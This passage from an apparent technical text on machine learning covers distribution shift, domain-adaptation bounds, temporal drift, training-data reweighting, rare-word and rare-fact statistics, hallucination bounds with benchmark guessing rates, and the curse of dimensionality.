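- **Input shift** (or covariate shift): the inputs change, but the relation between input and label stays the same. The shop starts selling headphones, and its reviews now contain words like "Bluetooth", but any given review still deserves the same label as before.
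- **Label shift**: the frequencies of the labels change. A faulty batch of kettles raises the share of unhappy customers from 10% to 50%, though unhappy customers write as they always did.
- **Concept drift**: the relation between input and label changes. "This blender is sick" used to be a complaint, and younger customers now mean it as praise.

Label shift can reverse the best prediction even if nobody writes differently. Suppose the word "returned" occurs in 30% of unhappy reviews and 5% of happy ones. When 10% of customers are unhappy, a review with this word is unhappy with probability 0.03/(0.03 + 0.045) = 40%, so "happy" is the better guess. When half are unhappy, the probability is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.025) = 86%. The probability of the label given the word has changed too, so the kinds of shift overlap.

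A model that has learned the right relation between inputs and labels over a wide enough range of inputs can still predict well when the inputs shift, but it cannot learn a new relation from old data, however much there is. Many benchmarks test only input shift, which is the easier case. Liu and Cui report how models trained on one group and used on a second compare with the best model for the second group. The difference was small on several widely used tabular benchmarks, which means that the relation between inputs and labels was mostly the same in both groups. Success on such benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle concept drift, where that relation changes.

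### What an average error conceals

Suppose 95% of the data come from one source and 5% from another, and a classifier errs on 4% of examples from the first and 40% of examples from the second. Its average error is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 40% = 5.8%. If people then use it equally often on both sources, the average rises to 22%, and if they use it only on the smaller source, to 40%, even though its error on each source stays the same.

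A larger test set from the original mixture would not have given any warning, since 5.8% is the correct average error for that mixture. Breaking the errors down by source would have given one, because the small source makes up a twentieth of the data but produces about a third of the mistakes (2 of the 5.8 percentage points).

### When writers disagree

In that example, a better model might do well on both sources, but no model can when the sources contain different answers to the same question. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, point out that people complete a sentence such as "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with different names. In supervised learning terms, each writer labels the same input by a different rule.

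If 60% of writers continue a text with "Roger Federer" and 40% with "Serena Williams", a model that always answers "Federer" is right 60% of the time, and no fixed answer does better. More data only makes the estimate of that 60% more precise. A language model can instead give each name its true probability. This is the best possible prediction, but its average loss is still 0.97 bits. If the model picks its answer at random with those probabilities, it matches the writer only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

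A model that knows who is writing can make fewer errors, and Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement. Let ε be the probability that two randomly chosen writers call for different answers to the same input, and let γ be the smallest margin by which the best answer beats the second best once the model knows the writer. Then the lowest achievable error falls by at least γε/2. In the tennis example, each writer always gives the same answer, so γ = 1, and ε = 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The error must therefore fall by at least 24 percentage points, and it actually falls by 40.

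The same theory explains why pooling often works well. If one rule is right for every source, knowing the source cannot lower the minimum error. For example, a drawing and a photograph of a dog have the same label. When Zhu and colleagues gave a large image model the type of each image (photo, painting, cartoon or sketch), its accuracy stayed at 98.6%.

Text lies between these extremes. A language model usually isn't told who the author is, but the earlier part of a document often gives clues. The 60% limit therefore applies to the sentence on its own, but may not apply to the same sentence on page ten of a fan's memoir about Federer.

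### A bound on the error in a new domain

A shop that wants to use its classifier on another site's reviews may have plenty of text from that site but no labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for this situation. They call the labelled data the source domain and the new data the target domain. For yes-or-no labels, every model h in the set H satisfies

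L_target(h) ≤ L_source(h) + ½d + J

In words, the error on the target is at most the error on the source, plus half the distance between the two sets of inputs, plus the error that even the best shared model would make:

- L_source(h) is the expected error on the source, which the shop can estimate from labelled source examples.
- d measures how different the inputs look to models in H. For any two models in H, compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The distance d is twice the largest difference that any pair produces. The shop can estimate it from unlabelled text.
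- J is the smallest total of source error and target error that any single model in H achieves. It depends on the target labels, so nobody can estimate it without them. (Ben-David and colleagues call it λ.)

The proof compares h with the model h* that achieves J. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree at most ½d more often on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

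One can estimate the distance by training a classifier to tell source texts, labelled 0, from target texts, labelled 1. If its error rate is e on equal numbers of both, then ½d is roughly 1 − 2e. A classifier that does no better than chance gives a distance of zero. The formula is approximate because an exact calculation requires the best possible classifier of a particular kind, and finding it usually takes too much computation. With a finite sample, the bound also needs a term for sampling error.

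The tennis example shows how much can depend on J. Suppose everyone in the source writes "Federer" and everyone in the target writes "Williams". The inputs are identical, so d is zero, and a model that always answers "Federer" has zero error on the source. These are the two quantities that the shop can measure. But the model is wrong about every target example, and J is 1 because any answer is wrong in one domain or the other.

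Many methods try to reduce the divergence d between domains by mapping the inputs to a representation in which the domains look alike. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that aligning the domains this way cannot make the target error small if no single classifier does well on all of them.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. A classifier could probably tell newspaper sentences from tweets with an error of about 2%, which would make ½d about 0.96. The bound is then nearly vacuous, even if words like "excellent" mean the same in both. For text, the bound seldom gives a useful number, so its main use is to identify what successful transfer depends on.

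Even a few labeled examples from the target domain help. Ben-David and colleagues consider a spam filter trained on many people's email and a new user who has marked a handful of messages. The learner can minimize a weighted error that gives weight α to errors on the new user's messages and 1 − α to errors on everyone else's. This weighted error differs from the new user's error by at most (1 − α)(½d + J). A larger α reduces that difference but makes the result depend more on chance, because it relies more on a few messages. In their experiments on classifying sentiment, intermediate weights worked better than using only one domain or counting every example equally.

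### Differences between reviewers

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, includes a set of Amazon reviews grouped by reviewer. The task is to predict each review's star rating from its text. A model trained on the pooled data was right 71.9% of the time on average, but its accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. For the reviewer at the 10th percentile, it was 53.8%.

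Some of this spread is due to chance, because each reviewer contributes only about 75 test reviews. If the model had been equally accurate for everyone, chance alone would have put the 10th percentile at 65.4%. The remaining 11.6 points come from real differences between reviewers. Accuracy at the 10th percentile was low even among reviewers whose other reviews were in the training data, so unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain these differences.

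Zhu and colleagues used the same data to test whether a model predicts a review's star rating better when it is also given 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. They trained on 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people and tested on 1,334 other people. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and 10th-percentile accuracy rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. These gains are small, given that repeated runs varied by about a point. Apparently, how a person writes is of little help in predicting how generously they rate.

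Zhu and colleagues found a much larger gain on a second task, where the model predicts how positive a particular annotator will judge a sentence to be on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 90.5% when the model received a profile of the annotator with a dozen entries, such as age, income and politics. But they do not say whether the test annotators had also labelled training sentences. If they had, the model could have used such detailed profiles to identify individual annotators, and it might do much worse with annotators it had not seen in training.

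### Drift over time

Text from different periods can also be seen as coming from different sources, and a model in use has never been trained on the most recent one. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on language models trained on Polish texts from before 1918, describes two early studies of the problem. In 2021, Lazaridou and colleagues showed that language models do worse on text from after their training period, and that making them larger does not solve this. In 2022, Luu and colleagues found across eight tasks that further training recovers only part of the lost performance.

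*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) isolates the effect of the year in which text was written. The experiment used three large collections of web text that begin in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025. For every year in each collection, the researchers trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens, then tested it on all the years. They subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year itself, so that years with harder text would not distort the comparison. The excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between the training year and the test year. It grew faster when the training text was the older of the two, as it is for every model in use. This is probably because people keep writing about old events but can't write about events that haven't happened yet.

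Some of this drift has causes other than changes in how people write. All three collections draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl extended its coverage and the number of websites in the collections doubled or tripled. AI-written text increased after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but the long-term trends began years earlier.

Drift doesn't always make a task harder. Thomas and colleagues also tested two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on material from different years. The models did worse on newer scientific papers when identifying which paper a passage cited, but better when answering questions about more recent news articles.

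Holzinger and Colletti measured drift in smaller models that predict star ratings from 300,000 Amazon reviews written between 2014 and 2023. They trained each model on all reviews up to a given date and tested it on later ones. They averaged the squared error in stars so that each rating counted equally. The models that process words in order fitted their own period best but deteriorated most, with their error rising by up to 0.128, to about 0.82. A simpler model that ignores word order had an error that started at about 0.76 and rose by between 0.075 and 0.089.

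Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a model accurate in its own period are often the first to lose their value, and that the ranking eventually reverses. But by these averages, the models that process words in order were still slightly more accurate on later reviews. A fast decline matters less if a model starts out more accurate. The same caution applies to a finding from the FreshBench benchmark, cited in *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), that newer language models are more capable but often decline faster.

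On a second task, sorting scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects, most models lost only about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Both results probably understate the effect of time, because all the models used representations from language models that had been trained on text more recent than some of the training periods.

### Changing the mix of training data

Developers of language models can replace λⱼ, source j's share of the available text, with a weight wⱼ that they choose. They usually do this by drawing more or less text from source j, so that training minimizes w₁L₁(h) + w₂L₂(h) + …. With 9,500 examples from one source and 500 from another, equal weights make each example from the small source count 19 times as much as one from the large source.

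Weighting the two sources equally makes the average less precise, because half the weight falls on only 500 examples. If the examples are independent and their losses vary equally, the effective sample size drops from 10,000 to 1/(0.5²/9,500 + 0.5²/500) = 1,900.

Reweighting also can't help a model that can't fit both sources. In the example with exclamation marks, giving effusive writers more than half of the weight would move the threshold from 1 to 5, and the model would then misjudge half of the reserved writers. Reweighting can't settle matters of opinion either, such as who is the greatest tennis player. It helps most when one model could do well on every source but was trained on too little data from some of them.

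Some methods adjust the weights during training. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), for example, gives more weight to the sources on which the model currently does worst. On the Amazon reviewers, it did worse than ordinary pooling even for the sources it was meant to help. Zhu and colleagues list a 10th percentile of 53.3%, compared with 54.2% for pooling, and an average of 70.0%, compared with 72.0%. According to *WILDS*, giving equal weight to each star rating did not raise the 10th percentile either. Liu and Cui report similarly disappointing results on images and tabular data, both for robust methods and for those that look for relations that hold in every source. They attribute these results to unchecked assumptions about the data.

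Developers of language models nevertheless routinely reweight their training data. Thomas and colleagues note that the developers of OLMo 3 and Qwen3, two families of open models, used more text on science, mathematics or reasoning late in training. Methods such as Nvidia's CLIMB automatically search for a good data mixture.

Thomas and colleagues tested whether the weights could also depend on the age of the text. They trained models on either all the text in a web collection up to a given year or only the last five years of it, and compared how well the models predicted text from the following year. Training on only the recent text usually gave better results on web pages and on medical papers from the PubMed database, but not on papers from arXiv, an archive used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists.

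Another experiment tested training on labelled examples when the budget for experts is limited. The task was to identify the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability from its description. Training on examples from the most recent year instead of all earlier years raised accuracy on the next year's vulnerabilities by 2.6 percentage points on average.

Thomas and colleagues do not recommend discarding old text, because earlier work found that repeating it helps models retain what they learned. They suggest sampling text less often as it ages, but their experiments compare only all-or-nothing choices. The best policy also depends on the subject, so developers have to test candidate mixtures on recent text from the intended use. When Thomas and colleagues chose between the two training sets by performance on the latest year's text, they picked the better one 97% of the time. When they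 tested on five-year-old web pages instead, they picked the better one 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

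## Why most words, phrases and facts are too rare to learn from counts

Even if all text came from one source and never went out of date, most of the distinct words in it would be rare. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency in a large collection of text is roughly proportional to one over its frequency rank, so the hundredth most common word occurs about a hundredth as often as the most common one. A few frequent words therefore account for much of the probability, and a huge number of rare words share the rest (Lauer, 1995, *Designing Statistical Language Learners*).

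Suppose the shop's 10,000 reviews have 100 words each, a million in all, and their 30,000 different words follow Zipf's law exactly. The most common word then occurs about 92,000 times, and the 100 most common words make up almost half of the text. The 20,000 rarest words make up a tenth of it and occur about five times each on average. A classifier with one weight per word would have to learn two thirds of its weights from so few occurrences.

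Collecting more text brings in more rare words. By Heaps' law, a text of n words contains about K × n^β different words, where K and β depend on the collection. In *Introduction to Information Retrieval* (2008), Manning, Raghavan and Schütze fitted K = 44 and β = 0.49 to the Reuters news stories from which LIBSVM's rcv1.binary dataset is drawn. The formula predicts 38,323 different words in the first million, and the actual count was 38,365. With this exponent, ten times as much text contains about three times as many different words. The vocabulary keeps growing because writers keep adding new names, technical terms and misspellings.

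Zipf's law says that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank raised to some exponent. This exponent is usually close to 1 for common English words, but a Heaps exponent near one half implies that it is roughly 2 for rare words. The simple form of Zipf's law, which uses an exponent of 1 for all words, therefore overestimates how often rare words occur.

### The chance that the next word is new

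A sample contains information about what it is missing. Alan Turing found a way to extract it, which his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. Draw n items independently, and let pₓ be the probability of item x. The chance that x turns up exactly once is n × pₓ(1 − pₓ)^(n−1). Adding this up over all items gives the expected number of items seen exactly once. Dividing by n leaves the sum of

pₓ(1 − pₓ)^(n−1)

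over all items. Each term is the probability that one draw produces x and that n − 1 other draws did not. The sum is therefore the probability that the last of n draws produces something new. For large n, the next draw has almost the same probability of doing so, which gives the Good-Turing estimate:

P(next item is new) ≈ (number of items seen exactly once) / n

The derivation requires no assumptions about how many unseen items there are or how common they are. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, cite proofs that, for any distribution, the error is at most about 1/√n with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors.

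If 15,000 of the 30,000 distinct words in the shop's 1,000,000 words of text occur exactly once, the next word has a 1.5% chance of being new, and a new review of 100 words will contain 1.5 new words on average. Heaps' law predicts βV/n new words per word of text, where β is the Heaps exponent, V is the vocabulary size so far and n is the number of words so far. This is 0.49 × 30,000 / 1,000,000, or about 1.5% again. The two estimates agree because a Heaps exponent near one half means that about half of the vocabulary has occurred only once.

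Good-Turing needs independent draws. If the shop's file contained every review twice, no word would occur exactly once, and the estimate would be zero. Near-copies also lower the estimate, though by less, so it is too low for web text with many reposted pages.

A rare event with probability q is absent from n independent examples with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about e^(−nq). This falls to 5% when nq = ln 20 ≈ 3, so about 3/q examples give a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. For a one-in-a-million event, that is about three million examples. Estimating the event's probability takes far more data, because the typical relative error of a count is one over the square root of the expected count. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 occurrences, or 100/q examples.

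### Counting sequences, and what to do about zeros

These problems are worse for sequences of words. The shop's reviews contain 980,000 three-word sequences, counting repeats. Even if all of them were different, they would cover fewer than one in 27 million of the 27 trillion sequences that the vocabulary allows. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense that nobody will ever write, but counts alone don't distinguish them from sensible phrases that happen to be missing, which Lauer calls statistical zeros. A program that multiplies raw estimates gives probability zero to any sentence containing a statistical zero, however ordinary the rest is.

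Lauer defines data sparseness as having too few relevant examples for an estimate to be as accurate as the task requires. For an estimate of how often "kettle" follows "this noisy", the only relevant examples are the places where "this noisy" occurs, and the other 999,000-odd words of the reviews contribute nothing. Each further word of context splits the examples into smaller groups. Lauer describes two programs that decide which part of a sentence a phrase like "with a fork" belongs to. The second also used the noun after the preposition, which multiplied its parameter count by 1,000 to 10,000.

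For decades, the remedy was smoothing, which moves some probability from sequences that occurred to sequences that didn't. The simplest version adds one to every count, but it works badly. Suppose "very" occurs 1,000 times in the reviews and "good" follows it 100 times, so the raw estimate is 10%. Adding one to the count of each of the 30,000 words that could follow "very" lowers that estimate to 101/31,000, or 0.3%. If 300 different words actually followed "very", the 29,700 that never did now share 96% of the probability. Lauer reports that Gale and Church tested this method on English word pairs in 1994 and found that it can be worse than no smoothing.

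Better methods use the Good-Turing estimate to calculate how much probability to set aside for unseen sequences, and a второй technique, back-off, to divide it among them. If a three-word sequence is too rare, the program uses the frequency of its last two words, and if those are too rare, the frequency of the last word alone. Another option is to group words into classes. In one of Lauer's examples, a program that labels parts of speech has 80 labels and therefore 6,400 probabilities of one label following another. If these depend only on which of 10 broad types the previous label belongs to, the number falls to 800.

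All of these methods give up detail to gain evidence, and all still need some minimum amount of data. They also fail for long contexts. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) note in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that the number of distinct contexts grows exponentially with their length, and that deep networks can handle this because they learn what different contexts have in common instead of counting each one.

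### Facts that nothing else predicts

Back-off and neural networks both work because rare phrases resemble common ones. But a stranger's birthday can't be inferred from other people's birthdays, so a model that wasn't trained on it can only guess. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary and distinguish them from systematic ones, such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can get right by learning a rule.

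"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" proves that arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, lead models to hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements, even when every statement in the training data is true. The proof applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things occur in real text. If 20% of the facts in new text are missing from the training data, a calibrated model must put about 20% of its probability on statements that are also missing from it. Nearly all such statements that sound plausible are false, since each person has only one birthday and the other 364 or so dates are wrong. The model therefore produces falsehoods about 20% of the time. The share of missing facts can't be observed directly, but the Good-Turing method estimates it by dividing the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data by the number of training examples.

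Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Each question has one correct answer, which the theory treats as drawn at random from a set of possible answers, independently of all the other questions. The training data consist of N independent examples, each a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate s is the number of questions that occur exactly once with an answer, divided by N. With probability at least 99%, whatever the learning algorithm, the model's error rate satisfies

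error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, which is 364 for birthdays. The term δ measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability, under the model and in real text, of all responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/E.

With a billion training examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the two middle terms are each about half a percentage point, so at least 18.9% of the model's responses are wrong. With 10,000 examples, the term that depends only on N is 0.9, which makes the bound negative, so it gives no information about the error rate. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly tight by constructing a calibrated model whose error rate is no more than about s.

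The theorem allows a model to memorize perfectly every fact it saw once. The errors it guarantees are on questions that never came up in training, and it uses the singletons only to estimate how common those questions are. The error rate is an average over questions drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so people who ask mainly about obscure subjects should expect a higher rate.

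More data reduces the singleton rate, but slowly. If facts accumulated like the words in the Reuters stories, a hundred times as much text would cut the rate to about a tenth. No one has measured how fast it falls for facts in general, and the speed surely differs between kinds of fact. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about who ate what for lunch describe something mentioned nowhere else, whereas titles of research articles usually appear in several places. Their theory so gives no reason for a model to invent references, but models have invented them, perhaps because they lacked the capacity to store all the titles.

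The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the model is calibrated, meaning that δ is small. A model that replied "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question would make no errors, but it would have a large δ, because real text about unfamiliar people mostly states facts about them. Ordinary training on next-word prediction pushes δ towards zero. If δ is not zero, scaling the affected probabilities up or down would lower the training loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment will tend to make it. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after its initial training and less so after reinforcement learning, which fits this account.

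### Frequency and accuracy in practice

The theorem treats a fact as known after one appearance, but real models usually need more. *NanoKnow* (2026) searched the public training text of nanochat, a family of small open models, for documents supporting the answers to two standard sets of quiz questions. On both sets, the models were more than twice as accurate when over 50 documents supported the answer as when only 1 to 5 did. Most of the questions had 20 or fewer supporting documents.

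Part of that difference may come from questions about well-documented subjects being easier, rather than from memory. Even when the models had relevant text to read along with the question, accuracy generally rose with how often the answer appeared in training.

Larger models learn more facts, but rare facts remain harder for them than common ones. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) tested models by having them write short biographies. With Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a substantially smaller share of the claims were correct for rarely mentioned people than for famous ones. A model with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on everyone, so frequent mention isn't enough if the model is too small. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites earlier studies in which larger models also recalled rare facts much less well than common ones.

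The limit on how many rare facts models can recall can change. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 specialist questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models must answer from memory, without searching the web. When the test came out in November 2025, the most accurate models got 39% right. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, reports on its *All evaluations* page that the best score a year later was 67%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

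### Declining to answer

A model doesn't have to guess. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial program that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The bound applies to models after next-word training, before developers train them further on how to respond.

Kalai and colleagues say models still guess after this second stage largely because of how developers score them. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess can never do worse than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model that it will lose t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a stated threshold. If t = 0.9, for example, it loses nine points. A model that is right with probability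 p then expects to gain p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t.

AA-Omniscience follows the same idea and deducts one point for a wrong answer, and models are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model did not get right to which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. This rate measures guessing, unlike the share of all answers that are wrong, which also depends on how much the model knows.

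In autumn 2026, the guessing rate varied widely between leading models. The table uses scores from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy is calculated from its overall score.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Guessing rate on the rest | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 48% | 4% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 58% | 11% | 5 |
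| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | about 65% | 50% | 17 |

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest guessing rate among these leading models, 59%. Only one model was more accurate than Astra. Guessing therefore doesn't seem to be just a symptom of missing data, since the models that know most should then guess least. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis measured a guessing rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, so a model can evidently learn to decline to answer without learning many facts.

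Rare data therefore limit how many questions a model can answer, while how often it makes up answers to the others seems to depend mostly on how its developers trained it. But this conclusion comes from comparing finished products, whose developers changed many things at once. The rate of made-up answers also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) records a rate of 15% for that model in September. A month later the rate was 4%, after Artificial Analysis had replaced or revised some of the questions.

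Caution may also reduce the number of correct answers. In September, Argon got 50% right and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model at the time, got 63%. Argon may have learned fewer of the answers, or it may have declined questions that it would have got right. Astra gave wrong answers to about 19% of all questions and Argon to 7.5%, so with a penalty of one point per wrong answer their scores were almost equal, at 43 for Astra and 42 for Argon. With a penalty of nine points, the same answers would have scored about −107 for Astra and −18 for Argon, although both models might have declined more often if they had been told about the penalty.

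## How much data high dimension demands, and why large networks need less

A program can also treat each example as a point in space, with one coordinate per feature, and assume that nearby points have similar labels. It then gives a new review the label of the old reviews most like it. This works only if some training examples are nearby, and the number of examples needed to ensure that grows very quickly with the number of features. The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for this kind of growth, which he encountered in dynamic programming, a method for planning decisions in stages.

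### Neighbourhoods that are not local

Suppose the examples are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube with sides of length r contains a share r^d of them, where d is the dimension. To contain 1% of the examples, it needs sides of length 0.01^(1/d):

| Dimension | Side of a cube holding 1% of the data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.955 |

In 10 dimensions, this neighbourhood covers 63% of the range of every feature, so the examples in it may have little in common. A smaller cube, with sides of 0.1, has only one ten-billionth of the total volume, so we would need ten billion examples to get one inside it on average.

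In high dimensions, random points also end up almost equally far from one another, an effect called the concentration of distances. The Euclidean distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. For two random points in the cube, each squared difference averages 1/6, so the distance in d dimensions is about √(d/6). Its standard deviation stays near 0.24 in any dimension. In two dimensions, the average distance is 0.52 and the standard deviation is almost half of that. In 1,000 dimensions, the average is 12.9 and the standard deviation is less than 2% of it.

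*Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) reports that 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube are 2.87 apart on average, and that a point's nearest neighbour is typically 1.97 away, or 69% of the average. In a square with the same number of points, the nearest neighbour would be about 0.005 away, or 1% of the average distance there.

### When distances concentrate and when they don't

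Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* that distances concentrate, making the nearest and farthest points almost equally far away, if their relative variance (the variance divided by the square of the mean) goes to zero as the dimension grows. They observed the effect with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. Durrant and Kabán proved the converse in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, so nearest neighbours stay meaningful if the relative variance does not vanish. According to *New Instability Results for High Dimensional Nearest Neighbor Search* (2009), Hsu and Chen also proved that the condition is necessary for concentration.

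Independent features of similar size meet the condition, as in the cube. Features with a common cause may not. Suppose every feature is the sum of a hidden variable z, which all features of an example share, and independent noise with variance v. For two examples with hidden values z₁ and z₂, the squared distance divided by d approaches

(z₁ − z₂)² + 2v

This still depends on how much the hidden values differ, regardless of the number of features. A document's topic plays a similar role because it affects the counts of thousands of words at once.

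Features without a common cause only add noise. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which a point's true nearest neighbour has only a 50% chance of appearing closer than its true farthest neighbour. Extra features help only if they add enough information to distinguish the two neighbours.

### Hubs

In high dimension, a few points also become neighbours of very many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call these points hubs. They list the k nearest neighbours of every point and count how often each point occurs in the lists. The average count is always k, but the counts can be very uneven. They measure this unevenness by skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean in units of the standard deviation. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and large when a few points have very high counts.

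For 10,000 random points in a cube and k = 5, the skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100. For normally distributed points, it reached 19.2 in 100 dimensions.

Hubs tend to be points near the centre of the data. Among normally distributed points in 100 dimensions, a point two standard deviations closer to the centre than usual has an average distance of about 13.1 to the others, compared with 14.1 for a typical point. Distances from a typical point have a standard deviation of only about 0.9, so this difference makes the central point much more likely to be among other points' nearest neighbours. In three dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours are the points around it, and being near the centre does little to make a point a neighbour of many others.

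Radovanović and colleagues also measured hubness in 50 real data sets, six of them text. The documents were represented by word counts, in some cases weighted by tf-idf, and k was 10:

| Text collection | Documents | Features | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 2,000 | 11,885 | 8.8 |
| News stories (dexter) | 300 | 20,000 | 4.0 |
| Web directory, computers | 697 | 1,168 | 2.1 |
| Newsgroup posts | 1,999 | 7,827 | 2.0 |
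| Web directory, sports | 752 | 1,185 | 1.6 |
| Transcribed news | 201 | 3,029 | 1.2 |

Hubness also occurs in learned vectors. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, studied models that turn a text into a vector, typically of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. On newsgroup posts, the vectors from four such models had a skewness between 6.6 and 11.5. Some of the hubs were empty messages, and ten of these each appeared among the ten nearest neighbours of more than 100 texts.

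Nielsen and Hansen then transformed each feature to follow a normal distribution, scaled every vector to the same length, and replaced distances with a measure of whether two texts are each among the other's near neighbours. This reduced the skewness to about 2. The error rate of a classifier that gave each post the label of its neighbours fell from 30–32% to 27–30%. On two other collections, where the skewness was already about 2, the adjustments made almost no difference.

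Hubs are harmless in the comparison a language model itself makes between a context and each possible next token. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, define the distance between a context and a token as 1 minus the token's predicted probability. They prove that this distance doesn't concentrate as the vectors get longer, unless the model gives all tokens nearly equal probability in every context. In five models with about 7 billion parameters, some tokens were still among the ten likeliest in over 10,000 of 50,000 contexts, but these hubs were common tokens, such as "the" and the comma, which are often good guesses. On one dataset, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it wasn't.

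When Nielsen and colleagues compared contexts with each other by Euclidean distance, the hubs were texts unrelated to their supposed neighbours. High dimension is therefore more of a problem when people use a model's vectors to search or group texts than when the model makes predictions.

### Stone's rate

How much data a learner needs in d dimensions depends on what it may assume about the function it is learning. Suppose it sees n noisy values of an unknown function at random points in a cube, and knows only that the function has s derivatives of limited size. In 1982, the statistician Charles Stone proved that the best achievable average squared error then falls as

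n^(−2s/(2s + d))

For s = 1, a simple method reaches this rate. It divides the cube into small cubes with sides of length h and predicts, in each one, the average of the values observed there. The function varies within a small cube by an amount proportional to h, which adds about h² to the squared error. Each average uses about n × h^d examples, so noise adds about 1/(n × h^d). Smaller cubes reduce the first error and increase the second. The two are equal when h^(2+d) = 1/n, and each is then n^(−2/(2+d)).

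No method can do better on all such functions. A function might rise slightly in some small cubes and dip slightly in others, with no pattern, so only examples from a given cube show which it does there.

To make the squared error ten times smaller, the learner needs 10^(1 + d/(2s)) times as much data:

| Dimension d | Derivatives s | Extra data for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32 times |
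| 10 | 1 | 1,000,000 times |
| 10 | 5 | 100 times |
| 100 | 1 | 10^51 times |

For the shop's 30,000 word counts, with s = 1, the factor would be 10^15,001. The factor depends on the ratio of d to s, so more smoothness lowers it.

These figures describe the worst case over all functions with s derivatives. Every method learns some smooth function this slowly, but that function may be nothing like the ones people want to learn. If the function is linear, for example, the error of ordinary least squares is roughly proportional to d/n, so ten times as much data cuts the error about tenfold in any dimension. Stone's theorem is therefore of little use for a particular task unless smoothness is all we know about it, and real data usually have more structure than that.

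### Low intrinsic dimension

Many data sets fill only a small part of the space that their features define. Photographs of a rotating cup have millions of pixels each, but if only the angle changes between them, one number determines every pixel. The intrinsic dimension of a data set is the number of coordinates needed to describe where the data lie.

One can estimate a dataset's intrinsic dimension by counting how many examples lie within a growing distance of a given one. Doubling the distance doubles the count on a curve, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2^k in k dimensions. By an estimate of this type, a set of handwritten digits in Radovanović and colleagues' collection has 240 features but an intrinsic dimension of about 12, and a set of measurements for detecting ovarian cancer has 15,154 features but an intrinsic dimension of about 10.

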